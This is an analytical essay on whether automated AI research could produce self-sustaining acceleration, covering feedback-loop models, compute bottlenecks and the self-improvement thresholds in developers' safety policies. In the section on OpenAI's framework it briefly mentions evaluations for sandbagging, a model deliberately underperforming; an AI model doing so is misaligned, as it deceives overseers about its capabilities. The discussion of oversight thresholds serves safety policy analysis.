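### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration without dividing research into tasks. It uses the total elasticity *E*, which is the sum of the strengths of two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how easy it is to find further ones, directly in the first loop and through AI's capabilities in the second. Acceleration sustains itself when *E* exceeds one, whether or not people still work in the laboratory.

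The loop through AI's capabilities has three links, and its strength is the product of their elasticities. Let *a* be the response of new improvements to research effort, *b* the response of research effort to AI capability, and *c* the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If *d* is the strength of the direct loop, the condition is:

*d* + *abc* > 1

As long as *d* is below one, subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives:

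*a*/(1 − *d*) × *b* × *c* > 1

The first factor is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from growth rates, as Tadepalli does. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example. Data on training runs suggest that doubling effective compute raises the index by about 4.5 points, which makes *c* about 6.5 in natural logarithms. The condition therefore becomes:

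1 × *b* × 6.5 > 1, so *b* > 0.15

A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. For the next doubling to arrive just as quickly, those points must double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

There is little direct evidence about *b*, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with what AI has done so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made research staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggested, research effort has doubled every eight points. That is an increase of about 9% per point, which is too little for acceleration to sustain itself.

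Even this 9% is probably too high as an average. Surveyed employees tend to overestimate their gains, and human labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and chips for most of the rest, a fourfold uplift would raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise fast enough to pass the test. Suppose research effort rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold rise came in the last six. Effort would then have doubled every 4.2 points over those six, which is just fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

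The 15% threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. The next table uses other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x, for training at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x, for training at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
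| 3x, the baseline | 1 | 15% |
| 10x, for all stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the survey's 9% would already be enough. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the crossing has not happened, but it shows what companies would need to measure. The most useful figure would be the extra research effort each new model produces, rather than the total uplift since AI coding tools appeared.

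### Growth spurts

The sum of the loops can rise above one and then fall back below it. This happens in a growth spurt, when AI speeds up only some parts of model training.

Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. At first that process accounts for 90% of the cost, so making it cheaper greatly improves overall efficiency. As it gets cheaper, its share of the cost shrinks and further improvements matter less.

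Let *s* be that process's share of the cost. Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loop through AI's capabilities has a strength of *s*. The shrinking share also reduces the benefit of each further improvement, which subtracts 1 − *s* from the total. Overall progress accelerates when:

0.6 + *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1, so *s* > 0.7

When the process accounts for 90% of the cost of training, the total is 1.4 and progress accelerates. By the time the process is about four times cheaper, its share has fallen to 70%, training is three times cheaper, and the acceleration ends. Further improvements to the same process could never make training more than ten times cheaper than it was originally, because the other process still costs a tenth of the original total.

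A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that a laboratory can check cheaply, such as those that make a finished model run faster. New network architectures are harder because testing them may require expensive training runs. So a company might see self-sustaining acceleration for a few months without having passed any permanent breakpoint.

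### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to work. AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research while its usefulness in law, medicine or management improved much more slowly.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how strongly they respond to better algorithms, and on whether that response weakens. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.2%, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, and their growth slows. This could happen if better algorithms are enough for tasks that a computer can check, but other work needs data that is hard to collect.

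The boundary between narrow and broad is blurry. The narrow group would probably include much of programming and mathematics, which have large effects outside AI companies. A narrow system could also discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which might quickly improve AI's performance in fields with little data.

A safeguard tied to economic growth could therefore miss a narrow acceleration. One tied to the pace of AI research would detect it, but might take effect long before AI's abilities in most other fields had changed much.

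### Low-hanging apples

The models so far treat AI research labour as a quantity that can be added up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts instead by observing that AI agents find some improvements quickly and then stop finding more. It compares an algorithm's possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree.

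If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x* is the amount spent on people or agents, and *r* here is how quickly each finds apples, then:

apples left = *h* × e^(−*r*ₚ*x*ₚ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*r*ₚ*x*ₚ)

The subscripts *p* and *a* stand for people and agents. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so agents cannot pick the higher apples, however much is spent on them.

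Suppose people have already picked half the apples at every height, and an agent can reach the lowest 40% of the tree. If the agent picks everything within reach, the share of apples left falls from 50% to 30%. A second copy of the same agent would add nothing. When people resume picking, the effort that would have cut the share left from 50% to 25% now cuts it from 30% to 15%. The agent has given the laboratory a permanent head start, but people make progress at the same proportional rate as before.

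Each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so this model predicts a series of one-off jumps. In practice, companies release AI models so often that the jumps may merge into a fairly smooth curve. Human discoveries also open up new improvements for agents to find.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, illustrates the difference in reach between human and AI contributions. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and other laboratories have since adopted it for far larger models. Two of the AI contributions saved around 1% each by using faster library code and combining operations on the chip. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes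 in two days and found around 20 that helped, which together gave an improvement of about 11%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that METR measured the same pattern in dollars. Human labour on the speedrun costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents are much cheaper at first, but their progress levels off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is a problem for models which assume that doubling AI labour always doubles the work done. But the evidence concerns agents from the first half of 2026, and later ones should make more progress before levelling off.

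Agents can sustain an acceleration by themselves only if each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Suppose that collecting another 1% of all the apples raises the next model's reach by two points. If each point of height holds 0.6% of the apples, a model that reaches five points higher than its predecessor collects another 3%, so the next model gains six points and the one after that gains 7.2. If each point holds only 0.4%, the gains shrink from five points to four and then to 3.2.

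Whether the process sustains itself therefore depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current agents to find. A laboratory's progress could accelerate while such improvements are plentiful, then depend on people again when they become scarce. Nobody can count these improvements in advance, and the agents' success so far shows only that there were many easier ones to find.

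### Loops through the wider economy

More capable AI can also earn money, which pays for chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which advances in one make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

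Two feedback loops that would each fade out alone can sustain an acceleration together. Suppose feedback has a strength of 0.8 within software research and 0.6 within chip research, so they fall short of one, the threshold for accelerating alone, by 0.2 and 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in two linked sectors accelerates when the product of the links between them exceeds the product of the two shortfalls, which is 0.08 here. If a 1% advance in either sector raises the flow of improvements in the other by 0.3%, the product of the links is 0.09, just above the required 0.08.

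In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research while automating only 5% of other sectors makes growth infinite within six years, a mathematical singularity. People would still do most of the research outside software. A laboratory that tested only its own software feedback loop, while holding the supply of chips constant, could conclude that progress would fade even though the larger system was about to accelerate.

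This loop depends on more chips, so it would not be a software intelligence explosion. It would probably also be slower, since companies have to raise money and build data centres. The same loop can operate within one company, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors finance most of their spending. A loss of investor confidence could therefore weaken the loop even if the technology kept improving.

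### One crossing or several

The table compares the models on whether they contain a single breakpoint and whether progress could fall back afterwards.

| Model | One crossing? | Can the acceleration end? | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency returns | One lasting crossing, possibly after a temporary speed-up | Only if one of the returns falls | Chips for experiments and training |
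| Sum of loop strengths | Possibly one for each group of algorithms or abilities | Yes, when a bottleneck weakens a loop | A measured effect of AI capability on research effort |
| Apple picking | Jumps with each new model, and acceleration wherever apples are dense | Yes, where they are sparse | The cost of AI labour and the help AI gives to human researchers |
| Linked sectors and the economy | One for the whole system | Yes, if automation is too slow to overcome bottlenecks | The minimum time for each round of the loop |

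Tadepalli's acceleration looks the most permanent because the model keeps η, μ, λ and β constant at every level of technology. If research ran out of easy efficiency gains, efficiency returns could fall below one and the acceleration would end. The apparent disagreement about whether the acceleration can reverse therefore comes largely from an assumption that nobody has tested. Cunningham and colleagues' version is more flexible, but the elasticities can change at any time, so passing their test today does not guarantee passing it next year.

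The models also point to different signs for a laboratory to watch. Tadepalli's results make the falling cost of running AI the most important sign, because capability seems likely to improve fast enough. Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents are plentiful and that their limited ability is the problem, so cheaper agents would make little difference. A laboratory could test this by giving its agents ten times the budget on a problem where they had stopped making progress. If they started finding improvements again, cost was the main limit; otherwise, the laboratory would need a better model or a person.

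Ho and Whitfill noted that most growth models also assume a laboratory can always put more researchers to work at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because a laboratory has to divide research into useful separate pieces and then combine the results. Automation would probably still cause an explosion, though it could come later.

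The equations can also exaggerate what happens after a crossing. In Tadepalli's model, any self-sustaining acceleration makes the level of technology infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. In one of Ord's alternatives, AI capability squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Its growth rate keeps rising, but its level is finite at every date.

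For growth to become infinite, the time each trip around the feedback loop takes must shrink toward zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least two months, a laboratory could go around the loop at most six times a year, however much each model improved on the last.

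## Computing power as the remaining limit

A laboratory that no longer needs people still needs chips, and a shortage of chips may limit its progress as a shortage of staff once did. Most models so far omit this possibility. Tadepalli, for example, models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the other uses of computing power to future research. The omission matters a great deal unless extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

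### Three uses of the same chips

AI research uses chips to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments, and to train the finished model.

The number of chips available to run AI researchers determines how much AI labour a laboratory has. If these chips are scarce, automating the last human task changes little, as in the earlier example. Until recently, running AI researchers took up very little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

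Experiments and other exploratory work take most of the computing budget for AI research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on this computing power with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, they took 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on work such as trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. The breakpoint at returns to software research (*r*) above one assumes that research effort grows in step with AI labour, which may not hold if there are too few chips for this work.

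The final training run takes less computing power but is harder to avoid. A better training algorithm makes AI researchers more capable only after someone has trained a model with it. A shortage of computing power for this run therefore slows the feedback loop through AI's capabilities, and self-sustaining acceleration depends on that loop while people still do some of the work.

The three uses also compete for chips. If AI researchers occupy half of a laboratory's research chips, only half are left for experiments. Better software lets the AI researchers run on fewer chips, but the chips this frees can at most double the supply for experiments.

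### What companies bought as prices changed

Economists can infer how well one input replaces another from how buyers respond when prices change. If researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy many more chips per researcher. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio and pay the higher price.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. Their elasticity of substitution, σ, compares researchers with research computing power, whereas the earlier σ compared tasks. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do, which gives:

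ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

*K* is research computing power, *H* is the number of researchers, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing power. If wages double relative to that price, computing power per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ.

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. When researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use six times as much computing power per researcher. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in these years, and companies increased their use of it even faster than its relative price fell.

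The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. Yet wages became a smaller part of research spending. Companies weren't replacing the experiments with people, so the two inputs look like complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

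The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments at frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline, but they note that adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct. The baseline also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line of one, with a different calculation of chip prices.

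The second estimate has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices when training computing power stayed the same.

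Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs, instead of a third as much. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The study's 27 observations are also too few to decide between its two answers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

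### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

A small example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose a laboratory's research effort combines labour *L* and computing power *K* with equal weights, and both start at 1:

effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

AI then multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same. The table includes two values from Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that the value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

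| σ | Basis | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, baseline | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | Dividing line | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | Forethought, low end | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.7 | Manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Near 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the baseline, ten times the labour makes the laboratory's research effort 4.6 times as large. Under the frontier version, it doesn't increase research effort at all, because the extra researchers have no experiments to run. The three middle rows give similar results at ten times the labour, so a laboratory that had just automated its research could hardly tell whether its effort was limited to five times the old level or had no limit.

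Neither extreme value of σ is believable over a wide range. By the same formula, a laboratory with no research chips would keep about a third of its original effort if σ were 2.58, and even perfect planning of experiments would be worthless if σ were zero. All the historical evidence comes from years when chips per researcher were increasing, whereas automation would produce far more researchers per chip.

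Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above one, *r* still has to exceed one. If σ is exactly one, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed one, so *r* must be above two in this example. If σ is below one, no finite *r* is enough. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, in which case a constant number of human researchers could already have caused one.

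### Algorithms that need scale

Chips may also determine how useful a discovery is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for others left the total below a hundredfold.

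Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, the gain from switching to early Transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale multiplied it by only 2.6. Together these explain a gain of about 3,360-fold, roughly half the figure Tadepalli cited from the same research.

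The extrapolation is enormous, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted equations to historical models and found little sign that new algorithms changed how performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weaker evidence of how large that advantage is in frontier models.

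If they are right, even the growth of efficiency depends on the point of comparison. They describe a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same additional improvement. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, *r* would be about 0.6 by the first measure and zero by the second.

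Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean for automated research. In their example, capability equals training computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or training computing power, whichever is smaller. If training computing power is 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvements to the algorithm don't raise capability until the laboratory gets more chips.

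They also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because those researchers expected larger machines. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

### The months that training takes

Epoch AI points out that even a company that knew how to copy a rival's innovation would need a new training run of perhaps three months. The length of training runs for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a company would do better to start later with better algorithms and chips. Runs would reach that length around 2027.

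The best length for a training run depends on how fast technology improves. If it improves at a rate *g* per year, a run of *d* years ending on a given date achieves an effective computing power proportional to *d* × e^(−*gd*), which is highest at *d* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate. If automated research made software progress ten times as fast on unchanging chips, the best length would fall to about a month. Each run would then perform only about an eighth as much computation, so part of the gain from better algorithms would go to offsetting that loss.

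Forethought concludes that training time would delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson estimates that the acceleration would take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the acceleration would take more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one.

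### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Forethought replies that research depends on how many experiments can be run, not on how many chips there are. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. AI researchers would then increase both the labor and the number of experiments going into research.

Better algorithms don't allow more experiments if the experiments must keep pace with the frontier. The number of near-frontier experiments is research computing power divided by the computing power of a frontier training run, and better algorithms make both more effective in the same proportion. Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Gundlach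 and colleagues' results weaken that answer. If larger training runs made existing ideas more valuable, measured progress could have stayed fast while the discovery of new ideas slowed.

Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how well a chosen design will work is easier than recognising which new design will work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that one algorithm could even perform worse than another at small scale but better at large scale. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, says a key question in the debate is whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones.

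Whitfill and Wu add that extrapolation has to keep getting better to change the outcome. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size, they can run a thousand times as many, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. AI would have to learn from ever smaller experiments, at a ten-thousandth of the frontier size, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

The gain from choosing better experiments is also limited. AI could catch bugs before a run starts, drop unpromising ideas and stop each run once the result is clear. If a laboratory now learns something useful from one experiment in five, choosing perfectly would make its chips five times as productive but no more. Learning more from each result could increase the gain. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher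 were as good as the best.

Forethought gives more weight to the possibility of improving AI without large experiments. Fine-tuning, better prompts and software that helps a model use tools need far less computing power than new architectures do. A shortage of chips would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every way of improving AI. But the gains from an easy method may run out quickly, so that progress speeds up only briefly.

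With these replies in mind, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. This estimate is a judgement, so a wide range is appropriate.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose replacing some of this argument with experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and compare how much they discover. Another would test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. A third would separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. They admit that few organisations have the budget for a test at frontier scale.

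Gundlach and colleagues ran a small version of the scaling test, but they didn't vary the data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomly varies budgets for both labour and computing power among the evidence they wanted, and they cited no completed one. They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

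Two recent benchmarks partly address whether computing power limits AI research agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs, each only with others by the same agent and model, and found that runs using more computing power tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55). But the agents decided how much to use, and may have continued because their search was already going well. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents made little further progress after about nine hours and spent the remaining budget on retries, debugging and similar experiments. This suggests that they were limited by their own abilities rather than by a shortage of chips.

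A proper trial would vary the number of agents and the number of chips separately. If ten times as many agents on the same chips produced several times as much progress, the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate would be wrong. Judging by the earlier table, distinguishing a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 would be much harder and might take a hundred times as many agents.

### One-off gains and lasting acceleration

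The next table extends the example past the point of automation. AI multiplies research labour by ten, and labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency while the chips stay the same. The example uses an *r* of 1.4, the central estimate for computer vision before any correction for fixed chips, and assumes that parallel research wastes no effort. The figures show the growth rate of efficiency relative to its rate just before automation.

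| σ | At automation | After a tenfold efficiency gain | After a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone matters | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Only the first two rows show a self-sustaining acceleration. In the next three, automating the last human task produces a one-off rise in speed, which fades as ideas get harder to find. In the bottom row, it produces no rise. The Automated Coder would have an even smaller effect, since it supplies only part of the labour.

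The breakpoint at *r* = 1 stays the same if σ is above 1, moves to a higher value if σ equals 1, and disappears if σ is below 1. Training time only delays the acceleration, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

Self-sustaining acceleration could still occur through the wider economy, because real laboratories keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If computing power were the only limit on research, *r* were one, and computing power for research grew at that rate, software efficiency would also grow 2.5-fold a year, which matches Tadepalli's estimate of the recent pace. Progress would then accelerate only if better AI made the supply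 of chips grow faster.

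## What developers' thresholds are tied to

The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the returns to software research (*r*). Companies have mostly tied the thresholds in their safety policies to things their staff can picture more easily, namely whose jobs AI could do or how much progress has sped up.

### All the researchers, or twice the pace

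Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways the company can reach its threshold for automated research.

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is to have a model that could replace the company's whole research staff, including engineers, at a competitive price. This is full automation with a condition on price. The price condition makes sense because if the model were very expensive, there would be too little AI labour for automating the last task to matter much. But Anthropic would still reach the threshold if ideas were running out so fast that progress slowed afterwards.

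The other way is to double the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. It compares its pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

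This wording gives no reason to choose two rather than 1.9 or 2.5, and progress doesn't start to behave differently at a doubled pace. The doubled pace also might not last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Suppose that only labour matters and that staff growing 2.4-fold a year used to keep progress steady. To sustain a doubled pace, research effort would have to grow about 5.8-fold a year, with staff and AI's uplift each growing 2.4-fold. If the uplift stopped growing, the pace would drift back towards the old one.

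The requirement that the trend lead to greater acceleration comes closest to a natural breakpoint because it excludes a brief burst of speed, but it doesn't test whether progress has become self-sustaining. Progress could speed up further because AI was taking over more tasks or the company was buying more chips, even with the total elasticity *E* below one. Davidson makes the related point that a twofold speed-up from extra labour would rule out the most severe predictions of a shortage of chips for experiments, but not a shortage that begins to matter a little later.

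Google DeepMind also has one level for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by late 2027. Separate levels are useful because a company short of chips could automate its research without speeding it up much. The automation level corresponds roughly to the last human task. The acceleration level, like Anthropic's doubling, compares progress with the past and doesn't correspond to any particular breakpoint.

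### OpenAI's "Critical" level

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the framework's definition of the "Critical" level for self-improvement, which a model can reach by meeting either a leading or a lagging indicator.

The leading indicator in OpenAI's framework is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), at a pace OpenAI can sustain "for several months". Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard.

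The leading indicator requires the agent to be better than the people it replaces, which goes beyond replacing a human role. The definition gives no reason for the fivefold speed-up, but that figure roughly matches what full automation might do. By Redwood Research's formula, software progress must become seven times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. Forethought's simulation of full automation used a median of eight times, with a range starting at two. A company near the bottom of that range could automate all its research without ever reaching the lagging indicator.

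The essay's main complaint is that both indicators come too late. If "several months" means six and the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold, the essay estimates roughly three years' worth of progress before the threshold takes effect. The correct figure is two and a half years' worth, but assuming an instant jump is generous because it leaves out progress made while the pace was rising. If the pace instead rose exponentially from one to five over the preceding year, that year would add another two and a half years' worth. OpenAI would then have made about five years of progress in eighteen months before it had to stop.

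The essay also objects that the definition includes no measure of a "generational" improvement and no way to tell when two releases represent equal progress. Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve, one of the best available measurements, has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per doubling. The essay suggests that even a fivefold acceleration could fall within that kind of uncertainty.

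That goes a little too far. If the old and new rates each had an interval that wide and their errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one of about 2.2 to 11. A measured twofold speed-up would be compatible with 0.9 to 4.5, which includes no speed-up at all. The essay presents Anthropic's twofold threshold as the better choice. That threshold would certainly be reached sooner, but noisy data make it harder to verify.

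The objection about who decides is stronger. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), but none for self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

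The essay proposes that an independent body should order a halt when METR's time horizon at 50% success reaches two months, about how long a good researcher takes to produce a major conference paper. It calls the two-month threshold somewhat arbitrary. The proposal also needs a test that doesn't yet exist, since METR's tasks were already near the limit of what they could measure at sixteen hours.

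### Proposals from outside the companies

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) treats AI as dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, and gives reasons for choosing that threshold. AI that powerful could probably automate more than 75% of research tasks. If training requirements used to halve every year, they would now fall eightfold a year, which Forethought compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no more training compute. The pace might rise well beyond threefold soon afterwards.

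These are reasons for concern at around three, but they don't show that anything changes there. They would support a threshold of 2.5 or 4 nearly as well.

To get some warning, Forethought proposes that companies pause at a twofold speed-up unless they have strong protective measures, including security against a well-resourced state and outside approval of major decisions. The warning sign is three years' worth of software progress within eighteen months, plausibly because of AI. Measuring over eighteen months guards against flukes but delays the warning. Suppose the gain over the old pace doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift. Progress would then go from two to three times the old pace in five months. The eighteen-month test would be met seven months after the speed-up reached twofold, when progress would be 3.7 times as fast as the old pace.

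Forethought allows a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. In the same example, this would give about two months' warning. For sudden jumps, it suggests a separate test of whether AI can do enough research tasks on its own, such as five out of ten. This test has to be easy enough that any AI able to triple the pace of progress would pass it, but it doesn't have to measure the speed-up itself.

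The companies and Forethought use different units, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The next table converts them with Redwood Research's formula, which holds chips for experiments constant, and with Amdahl's law, assuming AI's share of the work takes no time. The table doesn't adjust for their different baseline years.

| Threshold | Software progress | Overall progress | Uplift needed | Share of work AI does |
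|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, warning sign | 2x | 1.7x | 3.5x | 72% |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | 2.5x | 2x | 5.3x | 81% |
| Forethought, dangerous capability | 3x | 2.3x | 7.4x | 86% |
| OpenAI, lagging indicator | 7x | 5x | 34x | 97% |

Anthropic's threshold therefore falls between Forethought's two, and only OpenAI's is close to full automation. The exact figures depend on a guess in the formula about how much research speeds up when staff work faster.

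*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds, neither of which is defined as a multiple of past speed. The thresholds came out of a two-day workshop with twenty participants. It was held partly because scientists had called in 2024 for a ban on AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

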